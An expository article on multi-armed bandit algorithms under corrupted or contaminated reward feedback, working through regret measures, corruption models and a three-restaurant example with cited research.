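# Bandit learning from corrupted feedback: when the apparent best arm is not the true one

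## Bandits, rewards and the ways feedback is corrupted

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. It aims for the largest total reward, so it must split its rounds between arms that have done well so far and arms it has hardly tried. The name comes from the slot machine, a "one-armed bandit" in American slang. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the subject to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient. Websites now use bandit algorithms to pick advertisements, page layouts and recommendations.

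The standard theory assumes that the learner sees the reward the arm produced. In practice, bots click on advertisements, rivals post fake reviews and sensors malfunction. The arm with the best observed rewards may therefore not be the best arm, and a learner that relies on those rewards can settle on the wrong one.

### Three arms, 10,000 rounds

In the stochastic version of the problem, each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and each pull draws a new reward from it. For example, a site might recommend one of three restaurants, A, B or D, to each of 10,000 visitors. (C has another meaning below.) A satisfied visitor counts as a reward of 1 and a disappointed one as 0. The initially unknown mean rewards are 0.70 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.40 for D.

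An arm's gap, written Δ, is the distance between its mean and the mean of the best arm. B has a gap of 0.10, D has a gap of 0.30, and A has a gap of zero. Regret is the reward a learner gives up by not playing the best arm throughout. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi separate two versions of it. Plain regret compares the learner's total with that of whichever single arm did best on the rewards that chance happened to deal out. Pseudo-regret compares it with the arm that is best in expectation, and it reduces to simple bookkeeping:

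pseudo-regret = sum over arms of Δ(arm) × expected number of pulls of that arm

A learner that pulls B 1,000 times and D 200 times has a pseudo-regret of 100 + 60 = 160. One that picks arms at random for all 10,000 rounds has about 1,330. Pseudo-regret is the weaker measure because it ignores luck, but luck alone can change a total by roughly √T, which would hide the differences between good algorithms. The regret figures for the three restaurants below are all pseudo-regrets.

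### How three algorithms choose

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms score each arm by how good it could plausibly be. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the version known as UCB1. After n pulls of an arm, its true mean very probably lies within a confidence radius of √(2 ln T / n) around its average so far. With T = 10,000, the radius is 0.43 after 100 pulls and 0.14 after 1,000. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest sum of average and radius, so it may choose an arm because its average is high or because the learner has barely tried it. If every arm's average equalled its true mean, UCB1 would pull B about 870 times and D about 155 times, for a regret of roughly 130.

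Arm elimination uses the same radius to decide which arms to drop. It pulls all surviving arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once the top of that arm's confidence interval falls below the bottom of another's. Under the same idealisation, it drops D after about 820 pulls of each arm. Separating B from A would take about 7,400 pulls of each, more than 10,000 rounds allow, so A and B share the remaining rounds and regret ends near 700.

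UCB and elimination both rely heavily on early averages because they treat each observation as an uncorrupted draw from the arm's own distribution. If that holds, an early reward is as informative as a late one, and a modest sample is enough to reject an arm. Rejecting bad arms early keeps regret growing only logarithmically in T. But a rejected arm then supplies few new observations under UCB and none under elimination, so there is little or no new data to correct a misleading early average.

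Exp3 was designed for the adversarial version of the problem, in which rewards may follow any sequence, including one chosen by an opponent. It works with losses (1 minus the reward) and keeps a running total of estimated losses for each arm. In each round it draws an arm at random, with probability proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss), where η is a small learning rate. It then divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that arm, adds the result to that arm's total, and leaves the other totals unchanged. For example, if arm A had a probability of 0.2 and its loss was 1, its total goes up by 5. The estimate can be far off in a single round, but it is right on average because A's loss is multiplied by five and A is drawn only one time in five.

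The randomness is essential because an opponent facing a deterministic rule can put a loss of 1 on the arm the rule is about to pick and 0 on another. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that this forces a regret of at least T/2. Exp3, with η set suitably, keeps pseudo-regret below √(2TK ln K) for every sequence, which is 257 in the three-arm case. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes a factor of √K in that bound to seeing one arm's loss instead of all K. The guarantee is weak over long runs, rising to about 8,100 at ten million rounds, while UCB1's idealised regret on the same arms is about 420. Niss and Tewari (2019) also point out in *What You See May Not Be What You Get* that the guarantee compares Exp3 with the best arm as judged by observed rewards.

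### Losing the best arm early

Suppose the site runs arm elimination and a rival of restaurant A turns every reward from A's first 205 pulls into 0. The confidence radius is then just under 0.30. A's average is 0, so its upper bound is just under 0.30, while B's average is about 0.60, so its lower bound is just over 0.30. The algorithm therefore drops A. It never pulls a dropped arm again, so A cannot return even if all later feedback is uncorrupted. The algorithm takes a while to separate B from D and then plays B to the end, with a total regret of about 1,350, slightly worse than picking restaurants at random.

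The rival altered only about 144 rewards, under 1.5% of the rounds, because the other 61 or so were already zeros. Inflating B's rewards at the same time requires even fewer changes. If A's rewards are all set to 0 and B's all to 1, elimination drops A after 74 pulls of each arm, with about 81 rewards altered.

A longer run does not protect the learner either. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) observe in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that corrupting on the order of log T early steps is enough to make elimination discard the best arm. With a million rounds instead of 10,000, the rival in the first version of the attack would need to corrupt about 307 pulls instead of 205, but the learner would lose at least 0.10 per round after discarding A, for a hundred times as long.

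UCB1 never eliminates an arm, but it can fail in much the same way. If A's first 45 pulls all return 0, its score stays at 0.64, below B's, until round 10,000. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) identify both families of algorithms as vulnerable to small amounts of corruption and propose a more robust one.

### Clean rewards and observed rewards

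The attack makes it necessary to distinguish the clean reward from the observed reward. The clean reward is what the arm produced before any interference, and μ is its mean. The observed reward is what the learner receives. The true best arm has the highest mean clean reward, and the apparent best arm has the highest mean observed reward. Without corruption, they are the same arm.

Suppose fake reviewers who always enter 0 submit a quarter of all reports on A, from the first round to the last. A's mean observed reward is then 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, so B, at 0.60, becomes the apparent best arm, though A is still the true best arm. The early burst of 205 zeros was different because honest feedback would have lifted A's average back above 0.60 by about its 1,435th pull if the algorithm had kept pulling it. With a steady stream of fake reports, A's average settles at 0.525 no matter how many more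 times the algorithm pulls it.

Click fraud is the standard example in this literature, and it can make an advertisement look better or worse than it is. Lykouris and colleagues describe a bot that repeatedly searches to trigger an advertisement but never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks worthless and a competitor's gains. Niss and Tewari describe malware that clicks on a company's advertisements to feign interest, and ordinary users who click at random to hide their tastes. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) adds click farms and fake reviews, which distort product rankings on shopping sites.

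Much corruption involves no adversary. An activity monitor may record vigorous arm movements as running in place. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, mention wrongly recorded drug responses and people who give their yearly pay when asked for their monthly pay. Careless answers also corrupt feedback, and Niss and Tewari cite research in which 2–30% of paid online participants gave low-quality responses even after screening for fraud. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, study corruption that does not depend on the learner's history.

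Deciding which feedback counts as clean sometimes takes judgement. Lykouris and colleagues list building works next door to a restaurant as a non-malicious corruption of its ratings. One could equally say that the diners did have a worse evening, so the low rating was accurate for the weeks it covered.

### Three ways to model corruption

The first way is to limit the total amount. Write r(a, t) for the clean reward of arm a in round t and x(a, t) for the observed one. The corruption budget of Lykouris and colleagues is a number C such that

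Σₜ maxₐ |x(a, t) − r(a, t)| ≤ C

The corruption budget C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. Because it limits the total size of these changes, ten changes of 0.1 in ten different rounds use as much of the budget as one change of 1. Altering all three arms in one round uses no more than altering only the arm with the largest change. A change to an arm that the learner did not pull still counts. The budget does not restrict when changes occur, so the early attack on A fits easily within it, at a C of about 144. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the same sum for problems where each arm is a vector and its mean reward is a linear function of that vector. Ghaffari and colleagues, whose learner shows a short list in each round, count only changes to the items on the list.

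A contamination rate, ε, limits how often corruption happens but not how large it is. In the model of Altschuler and colleagues, each pull yields a sample from the arm's true distribution with probability 1 − ε, and from an arbitrary other distribution, which may change from round to round, with probability ε. Because a single corrupted observation can be arbitrarily extreme, it can move a mean by any amount, so Altschuler and colleagues rank arms by their true medians instead.

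Niss and Tewari make the rate a hard cap, so that at every moment at most a fraction ε of the observations from each arm may be bad. With a cap of 5%, none of A's first 19 observations can be bad, though the 20th can, so an attacker cannot zero out 205 pulls in a row at the start. But over the whole run, the same cap permits up to 500 bad observations, far more than the 144 altered rewards that made the elimination algorithm discard A.

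Corruption can also be a fixed distortion of each arm's reward. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, assume that each arm has a function g, known to the learner, that turns its mean clean reward into its mean observed reward. Their main example is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965 in which respondents randomly scramble their answers to protect their privacy. If each restaurant visitor reports truthfully with probability 0.75 and reverses the answer otherwise, then g(μ) = 0.25 + 0.5μ. The observed means become 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.45 for D. The order stays the same here because all three arms share one g, but it may change when the functions differ between arms.

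Gajane and colleagues also describe an accidental distortion, in which a system that registers only positive clicks records a lost network packet as a lack of interest. A small budget C describes both cases poorly, because the distortion never stops. Randomised response at this setting reverses about 2,500 of the 10,000 reports.

### Before or after the pull

A corrupter may have to act before learning which arm the learner picks, or may be able to wait and see. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the learner first fixes its probabilities over the arms. The arms generate their clean rewards, and the corrupter sees those rewards, the whole history and the probabilities, and makes its changes. Only then does the learner draw its arm. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, reverse the order: the learner pulls an arm, and the adversary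 sees both the arm and its reward before choosing what the learner will observe. They reserve the word "attack" for this case and measure it by

Σₜ |x(aₜ, t) − r(aₜ, t)|

where aₜ is the arm pulled in round t, so changes count only on the arm the learner actually pulled.

The two sums are very different when the learner randomises. Suppose it pulls A with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and an adversary wants every observation of A to be 0. An adversary that must act before seeing which arm is pulled has to set A's reward to 0 in all 1,000 rounds, which takes a total corruption of about 700. One that acts after seeing the pull only has to change the reward in the 100 or so rounds when A is pulled, which takes about 70. The order makes no difference against arm elimination, because the learner rotates through the arms predictably and the adversary can work out in advance when it will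 pull A.

Current papers differ on whether the corruption can depend on the learner's action. In *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, the corrupter commits before the learner acts, while in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), the corruption can depend on the action drawn. Models with a contamination rate also differ in what the adversary knows and controls. Niss and Tewari's adversary sees the pull and knows all past and future clean rewards. Altschuler and colleagues define three adversaries of increasing strength. An oblivious adversary fixes the bad distributions in advance. A prescient one chooses bad values knowing every true reward, past and future. A malicious one can also choose which samples to corrupt based on their true values, as long as the overall rate stays at ε.

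## When corruption keeps the best arm on top and when it reverses the order

Whether the best arm still looks best depends on how far corruption shifts its mean compared with the means of the other arms. Corruption can change most of the rewards without changing which arm looks best, but a small change to the best arm's rewards can also put another arm above it.

### The shift condition

Write bᵢ for the change that corruption makes to arm i's mean reward, so that the arm's mean observed reward is μᵢ + bᵢ. Arm i then appears to lie below the true best arm by

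observed gap = Δᵢ − (bᵢ − b_best)

If this number is positive for every arm except the best, the corruption is order-preserving. If it is negative for any arm, the corruption is order-reversing, and zero means a tie. Only the difference between the shifts matters, so lowering every mean by the same amount doesn't change the number.

The fake reviewers who enter a 0 for a quarter of restaurant A's reports lower its mean by 0.175 and leave B's unchanged. This drop exceeds B's gap of 0.10, so B appears better. If they did the same to all three restaurants, the total corruption would be greater, but A would still lead B by 0.075, with observed means of 0.525, 0.45 and 0.30 for A, B and D. Lower arms can also change places without harm. Raising D from 0.40 to 0.65 puts it above B, but A is still first.

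Often we know only that corruption shifts each arm's mean by at most β in either direction. In the worst case, it lowers the best arm by β and raises a rival by β, so the best arm is certain to stay on top if every gap is larger than 2β. For the three restaurants, this requires a β below 0.05. If a gap is smaller than 2β, some shifts within the limit reverse the order and others do not, so knowing β is not enough to tell whether the best arm stays on top. If all the corruption consists of bad reviews, no rival's mean can rise, so corruption shrinks each gap by at most β and the best arm stays on top if every gap is larger than β.

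Corruption that shrinks the gap between two arms without changing its sign still slows learning. The number of pulls needed to tell the arms apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the pulls. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, Zhao and Tan (2026) study a family of linear problems with a fixed set of arms, in which the smallest gap, Δ_min, can be arbitrarily close to zero. They prove that, for large C and T, corruption can force regret of order √(C/Δ_min) on every learner, up to a ceiling of order √T. Roughly speaking, shrinking a small gap takes little corruption per round, so a corruption budget of C can hold the gap near zero for about C/Δ_min rounds, during which no learner can reliably tell the arms apart.

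### How much corruption closes a gap of 0.10

Over 10,000 rounds, A's rewards add up to about 1,000 more than B's, and corruption has to remove that whole lead to produce a tie. The budget C counts only the largest change in each round, so changing both arms by the same amount uses no more of the budget than changing one. Lowering A by 0.05 and raising B by 0.05 in every round therefore produces a tie at C = 500. A corrupter who can only lower A has to lower it by 0.10 per round, which requires C = 1,000. For T rounds and a gap of Δ per round, the threshold is TΔ/2 if the corrupter can change both arms and TΔ if it can only lower A, and anything beyond that reverses the order.

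Restaurant rewards are all 0 or 1, so a corrupter cannot subtract 0.05 from one. It can instead swap the two restaurants' results in rounds when A's visitor would be satisfied and B's would not. Each swap adds 1 to the total corruption and cuts A's lead by 2, so 500 swaps are enough. If the two restaurants' results are independent, about 2,800 of the 10,000 rounds allow such a swap.

The early attack on arm elimination had a C of only about 144. Averaged over all 10,000 rounds, it lowered A's mean from 0.70 to about 0.686, still well above B's. The algorithm eliminated A, the best arm, even though the corruption preserved the order of the arms' means over the full run.

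A contamination rate gives thresholds of another kind. Suppose a share ε of all observations, chosen at random, reads 0 for A and 1 for B whatever the visitor thought. The observed means are then (1 − ε)μ_A for A and (1 − ε)μ_B + ε for B, and A's observed lead is (1 − ε)Δ − ε. The order reverses once

ε > Δ/(1 + Δ)

which for a gap of 0.10 is about 9.1%. At that point both observed means are about 0.636.

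When the corrupter can alter reports on both arms, the share of false reports needed to reverse the order depends only on the gap between the means. When the corrupter can reach only one arm, it also depends on the level of that arm's mean. Reports on A average 0.70, so replacing one with a false 0 removes 0.70 on average. Reports on B average 0.60, so replacing one with a false 1 adds only 0.40. Reversing the order therefore takes false zeros in more than 14.3% of A's reports, or false ones in more than 25% of B's. At least when both means are above one half, it takes a smaller share of false reports to reverse the order by corrupting the better restaurant's reports than by corrupting the worse one's.

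These percentages assume that the false reports land at random, so many of them repeat what an honest visitor would have entered. The malicious adversary of Altschuler and colleagues picks its targets after seeing the true values. It turns only A's ones into zeros and only B's zeros into ones, so every false report changes a value, and any share above 5% on each arm reverses the order. The 500 swaps above are the same attack, since 500 is 5% of 10,000. All of these thresholds also depend on rewards staying between 0 and 1, so that no single false value can dominate a mean.

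### Treating all arms alike

Some common corruption rules preserve the order of the arms when applied equally to all of them. If the same share ε of every arm's reports comes from careless people whose answers average m, each observed mean is (1 − ε)μᵢ + εm. This multiplies every gap between means by 1 − ε, so the order stays the same even if 90% of the reports are careless. Randomised response preserved the restaurants' order for the same reason.

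A cap on rewards is also a single rule, but it can reverse the order. Consider a steady arm that always returns 0.55 and a risky arm that returns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky arm is better, with a mean of 0.60. If the recording system cuts every reward above 0.6 down to 0.6, the steady arm's observed mean stays at 0.55, while the risky arm's drops to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

The cap applies the same rule to both arms and never ranks a smaller reward above a larger one, but it lowers only high rewards, which only the risky arm pays. It therefore leaves the steady arm's mean unchanged and lowers the risky arm's by 0.24, more than the 0.05 gap between them. Any cap below about 0.917 reverses the order here. A floor can instead make the risky arm look better when it is worse. If the risky arm paid 1 only half the time, its mean of 0.50 would be below the steady arm's, but raising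 every reward under 0.2 to 0.2 would lift that mean to 0.60 and put the risky arm on top.

Capping extreme values is a standard defence against outliers. But a learner that caps rewards to limit the effect of false observations can cause the same reversal, even when no one corrupts the feedback.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant and then adding a constant always preserves the order of the means, because the means change in the same way. Other increasing rules can reverse the order for some pairs of arms. They cannot do so if, for every threshold, the better arm is at least as likely as the other to exceed it, a relation called stochastic dominance. Arms with 0/1 rewards always satisfy this condition, so a cap of 0.6 would change the restaurants' means to 0.42, 0.36 and 0.24, and A would still have the highest mean. The steady and risky arms do not satisfy it, because the steady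 arm is more likely to give a reward of at least 0.5, while the risky arm is more likely to give one of at least 0.9.

### Contamination that at most halves the gap

If the corruption leaves A in front by a known fraction of its original lead, a learner can allow for it. Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, showed that their algorithm, EXP3++, keeps what they call "logarithmic" regret as long as contamination does not, on average, cut the gap by more than half. They named this condition the moderately contaminated stochastic regime. Zimmert and Seldin (2021), in *Tsallis-INF*, restate it as two limits on the number of observations an adversary may have changed by round t:

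at most tΔᵢ/4 for each suboptimal arm i, and at most tΔ_min/4 for the best arm

The adversary chooses freely which observations to change, and each change moves an arm's total by at most 1. Without corruption, the best arm's expected lead over arm i after t rounds is tΔᵢ. Corruption can remove at most tΔᵢ/4 + tΔ_min/4 of this lead, and since Δ_min is no larger than Δᵢ, at least half of it remains. By round 10,000, the adversary may have changed 250 observations of A, 250 of B and 750 of D. If it uses all its changes to A and B to lower A and raise B as much as possible, the gap between the two arms falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

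EXP3++ adds a separate exploration rate for each arm to Exp3. It estimates each arm's gap as it goes and explores an arm less often when its gap looks large. If contamination has halved a gap, the algorithm pulls that arm perhaps four times as often as it should, which multiplies the regret by a constant but does not change how fast it grows. The regret is only loosely "logarithmic". According to Zimmert and Seldin, the regret of the 2014 version of EXP3++ grows as the cube of log T even without contamination, because estimating gaps under this kind of sampling takes extra exploration.

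*Towards Optimal Adaptive Wireless Communications in Unknown Environments* (2015), which adapts EXP3++ to wireless communication, replaces the figure of one quarter with any strength ζ below one half. The remaining gap is then (1 − 2ζ)Δ, and the main term of the regret bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ζ), which is 2 at ζ = 1/4 and 10 at ζ = 0.45. At ζ = 1/2, the gap may close.

For each arm, that bound includes regret of Δ per round over an initial period of at least e^(4/Δ²) rounds, which matters more than ζ does. For a gap of 0.10, this period is e^400 rounds, a number with 174 digits. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in the very long run, but gives no useful limit for 10,000 rounds or for any run that could take place. In practice, the worst-case guarantee that EXP3++ shares with Exp3 protects the learner.

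### Means that move while gaps stay fixed

The shift condition suggests another safe case, in which all the means move together. Zimmert and Seldin describe it under the name that Wei and Luo gave it in 2018, the stochastically constrained adversary. The means can change over time, and may even depend on what the learner has done so far, but the difference in mean between any two arms is the same in every round.

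Suppose bad weather lowers every restaurant's mean by 0.30, from 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40 on dry days to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 on wet days. A is ahead of B by 0.10 in either weather. But a learner that keeps a plain average for each arm can still get the order wrong if it happens to pull A mostly on wet days and B mostly on dry ones, because A's average will then be near 0.40 and B's near 0.60. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An adversary that can react to the learner's past pulls can cause it deliberately.

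Zimmert and Seldin simulated an environment in which the arms' means moved but the gaps between them stayed fixed. UCB1 had almost linear regret. So did Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Tsallis-INF, a relative of Exp3, had logarithmic regret. Zimmert and Seldin believe this was the first evidence that Thompson sampling is vulnerable in adversarial environments.

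The two relatives avoid this problem because they weight observed losses so that each arm's estimated total covers all rounds, including those in which the learner pulled another arm. On average, B's estimated total loss grows by 0.10 more per round than A's, whatever the weather. A learner that uses a plain average can still rank the arms wrongly when the right arm is on top in every round, because its sample may not reflect that order.

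This regime also arises without an adversary. In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two arms, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the arm with the highest utility u. In the version that Zimmert and Seldin study, arm i beats arm j with probability (1 + uᵢ − uⱼ)/2. They run two copies of a bandit algorithm, and each copy picks one of the two arms. If the restaurants' means serve as utilities, A wins 55% of its duels against B and 65% against D. For each copy, an arm's chance of winning depends on which arm the other copy picks, but A's chance is always 5 percentage points higher than B's and 15 higher than D's.

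The fixed-gap requirement can be loosened by allowing some slack in each round. *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (2024) assumes that in round t the best choice beats every other by at least Δ − sₜ in expectation, where sₜ ≥ 0 is the slack (the paper uses a different symbol). Rewards need not be independent or have fixed means. If the slack adds up to S over all T rounds, the best choice can fall behind in at most S/Δ rounds, and it stays ahead in total as long as S is below TΔ. For A and B that limit is 1,000, the same lead as before. A corruption budget of 500 can use all of this slack, because changing both arms by 1 in one round uses 2 units.

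### Errors that grow with the gap

A learner can also misrank arms when its feedback is clean, because it fits the wrong model. A linear bandit algorithm assumes that each arm's mean reward is a linear function of its d features. If this assumption is false, the fitted values differ from the true means even after unlimited data. The shift condition still applies, where bᵢ is now the error in arm i's fitted value.

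Analyses traditionally assume a single limit on the error for all arms, which leads to poor guarantees. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) gives the known regret as d√T + εT√d, up to logarithms, where ε is the error limit, so any fixed error produces regret that grows linearly with T. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, Liu, Yin and Wang (2023) instead proposed limiting the error at arm i to ρΔᵢ, which is proportional to the arm's gap Δᵢ. The model can then be very inaccurate for bad arms, but it must be accurate for good ones and exact for the best.

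If arm i's shift is at most ρΔᵢ, the best arm has no shift, because its gap is zero, and at least (1 − ρ)Δᵢ of every other arm's gap remains. The best arm therefore stays on top for any ρ below 1. With ρ = 0.7, the model's estimate may be off by 0.07 for B and 0.21 for D. A single limit for all restaurants would have to be below 0.05 to guarantee that the best one stays on top.

LinUCB, the linear version of UCB, has regret of order √T under this assumption without modification, although its designers assumed a correct model. The proof needs more than a ρ below 1, because ρ limits the error of the best linear approximation, while the function the learner fits also depends on which arms it has pulled most. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) summarise the result in *Bad Values but Good Behavior* as holding when the misspecification is "of low order".

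Model error of this kind turns out to be a form of corruption that pays for itself. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that any algorithm robust to corruption can handle gap-proportional error. Each pull of arm i involves an error of at most ρΔᵢ and adds Δᵢ to the regret, so the total error on the arms pulled is at most ρ times the regret. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most d√T + dC, leaving out constants and logarithms, where C counts corruption on the pulled arms. Putting in ρ × regret for C gives

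regret ≤ d√T + dρ × regret

and, if dρ is below 1, regret ≤ d√T / (1 − dρ). The corruption term has disappeared into the ordinary regret. The same paper adds a specialised algorithm for linear bandits that achieves the optimal rate, which this general argument does not.

The weak point is that the model must be exactly right at the best arm. This is hard to ensure by design because nobody knows beforehand which arm is best.

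### Badly wrong values, right choice

Banerjee and Gopalan drop the limit on error and ask when a misspecified model still ranks the best arm first. In one example, two arms have true means of 20 and 18. The model has one unknown number, θ, and sets the first arm's mean to 3θ and the second's to θ. No value of θ fits both arms. Data from the first arm alone would give θ = 6.67, data from the second alone would give θ = 18, and any mixture would give something in between. The fitted means therefore range from 20 and 6.67 to 54 and 18. Most of these values are far off, but 3θ is larger than θ whenever θ is positive, so the first arm always ranks first and a greedy learner always picks it.

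Even the closest fit, at θ = 9.5, misses each mean by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2. The uniform rule would require a gap above 17. The arms stay in order because the model overestimates the better arm by 8.5 and underestimates the worse one by the same amount, which turns a true gap of 2 into a fitted gap of 19.

The same model would fail if the means were swapped, with 18 for the first arm and 20 for the second. θ would still be positive for any mixture of data, so the learner would always choose the first arm and lose 2 per round. The learner succeeds in the original example because the model's built-in preference for the first arm happens to be correct.

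Banerjee and Gopalan give an exact test for a model with d features. For any d arms with linearly independent feature vectors, there is one solution for the parameters that reproduces those arms' means exactly. The test is whether the true best arm ranks first under every such solution. If it does, least squares on exact means will rank it first no matter how often the learner has pulled each arm, because every least-squares fit is a weighted average of these solutions. In the two-arm example, d is 1, the solutions are 6.67 and 18, and both put the first arm on top.

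When the test holds, LinUCB and ε-greedy both have regret of order √T on noisy rewards too, without modification. ε-greedy usually takes the arm that looks best but tries a random one with a probability that falls as 1/√t. Banerjee and Gopalan extend the condition to problems in which the features change from round to round and to some forms of reinforcement learning. The result is consistent with older ones showing linear regret under misspecification, since those concern the worst case among all problems with a given error. It explains why crude models often lead to good choices, but a learner cannot use the test to certify a particular model in advance, because the test requires the true means.

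### Reversals that pass and reversals that last

Corruption can also reverse the order temporarily. Suppose a rival turns all of A's rewards into 0 for the first 500 rounds, which takes a C of about 350. By then B's rewards add up to 300 and A's to 0. A then gains 0.10 per round on B, draws level at about round 3,500, and finishes the 10,000 rounds 650 ahead. At these reward rates, an initial burst of any length keeps A behind until about seven times that many rounds have passed.

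Whether the reversal caused by a burst of corruption is temporary therefore depends on the length of the run. A burst of about 1,430 rounds, with a C of roughly 1,000, keeps B ahead until round 10,000. In a run of 20,000 rounds, A would then have the second half to build a lead. If fake zeros instead make up a quarter of A's reports throughout, B gains another 0.075 on A in every round, however long the run.

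These totals count the reward each arm would have shown in every round, including rounds in which the learner pulled another arm. The learner may therefore never observe the recovery. If it uses arm elimination and drops A during a temporary reversal, it never pulls A again, even after the rewards return to their original order.

Besides moderate contamination, Seldin and Slivkins consider the adversarial regime with a gap, which allows for a bad start. The losses can be anything up to some round τ, which the learner does not know. From then until the end, one arm's cumulative loss must stay below every other arm's by a certain gap. In the 500-round example, A's average lead over B is at least 0.05 per round from round 7,000 onwards. EXP3++ has "logarithmic" regret here as well.

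The moderately contaminated regime allows much less corruption early on. Gupta and colleagues object that it is very restrictive and rules out "virtually any form of corruption in the early stages". With a smallest gap of 0.10, for example, the adversary may change one observation of A for every 40 rounds, so it cannot change any before round 40. The attack that made arm elimination discard A needed about 144 changes by round 615, when the regime allows only 15. A smaller gap tightens the limit further. With a gap of 0.01, the adversary cannot change any observation of the best arm before round 400.

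The wireless version of the theorem partly addresses this objection because it lets the contamination limits take effect only after τ rounds, which adds up to Δτ to the regret for each arm. For the limit on A to reach 144 changes, τ would have to be 5,760. Even leaving aside the e^400 rounds, that adds up to about 2,300 across B and D, while picking restaurants at random for all 10,000 rounds gives a regret of only 1,330. Over ten million rounds, 2,300 would hardly matter. The objection is therefore strongest for short runs and for fraud that starts on the day a product is listed.

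Over long runs, the regime allows more false observations than any fixed budget C, because their number can grow in proportion to time. In ten million rounds, A and B can each have up to 250,000. Zimmert and Seldin's bound for a limited budget grows with √(C log T). If C is proportional to T, this becomes √(T log T), which is no better than the worst-case guarantee.

### An open problem about cumulative gaps

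Tsallis-INF has a better regret rate than EXP3++ when rewards are clean, log T rather than (log T)³, so it would be useful to know whether it also tolerates moderate contamination. An earlier conference paper, *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019), claimed improved guarantees for that regime. Zimmert and Seldin withdrew the claim in *Tsallis-INF*, an expanded version of that paper, because the earlier analysis was incorrect. They pose as an open problem whether the algorithm achieves "logarithmic" regret in the two regimes of Seldin and Slivkins.

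These regimes define gaps through running totals, but the proof for Tsallis-INF requires the learner to lose some reward on each pull of a bad arm, apart from a limited total of exceptions. Suppose the learner pulls B 900 times in 10,000 rounds and loses 90 in clean rewards by doing so. If the adversary changes 250 observations of B from 0 to 1, all on those 900 pulls, the learner's observed total rises by 250, and pulling B appears to have helped. Over all 10,000 rounds, B's mean has risen only from 0.60 to 0.625, so the regime's condition still holds.

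Later work has mostly avoided the problem. *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm* (2017) reduced that algorithm's regret on clean rewards to the square of log T, but its new gap estimates rely on independent, identically distributed rewards. Under moderate contamination, only the worst-case guarantee of order √(KT ln K) remains. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) refines the bounds for fixed gaps and for limited budgets. More recently, *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves logarithmic regret for independent, identically distributed losses, and Zhao and Tan work with a budget C. The problem appears to be still open in December 2026, which leaves the 2014 version of EXP3++ as the algorithm with a guarantee for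 moderate contamination, despite its slower rate and very long initial period.

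## Which arm counts as optimal: clean regret and observed regret

When corruption reverses the order of the arms, either the true best arm or the apparent best arm could count as optimal. The choice depends on whether the regret formula adds up clean or observed rewards, and papers on corrupted bandits differ on this. A learner can therefore do very well by one paper's measure and very badly by another's.

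### Three formulas

As before, r(a, t) is the clean reward of arm a in round t, x(a, t) is the observed reward, and aₜ is the arm the learner pulls.

clean regret = maxₐ Σₜ [r(a, t) − r(aₜ, t)]

observed regret = maxₐ Σₜ [x(a, t) − x(aₜ, t)]

Both formulas compare the learner with the best single arm over the whole run. Clean regret uses the arm with the highest total clean reward, which over a long run is almost certainly the true best arm. Observed regret uses the arm with the highest total observed reward, which is the apparent best arm. The two benchmarks differ only when corruption changes which arm has the highest total.

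Each formula also has a pseudo-regret version, which averages over chance. For clean regret, this is the sum of each arm's gap times its number of pulls, as in the restaurant example. Gupta and colleagues mainly use this measure. Corruption affects it only by changing which arms the learner pulls.

They also describe a third measure, which leaves out every round the adversary has touched:

uncorrupted-rounds regret = maxₐ Σ over untouched rounds of [x(a, t) − x(aₜ, t)]

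The benchmark here is the arm that did best on the uncorrupted rounds. This is usually the true best arm, but an adversary that sees the rewards before choosing which rounds to corrupt can make it a different one. If the arms' results are independent, only A would satisfy the visitor in about 2,800 rounds, as before, and only B in about 1,800. An adversary that corrupts 1,200 of the rounds where only A would succeed leaves B ahead by about 200 on the rest. If C is the number of corrupted rounds, uncorrupted-rounds regret is within C of clean regret, because leaving out a round changes the comparison with any arm by at most 1.

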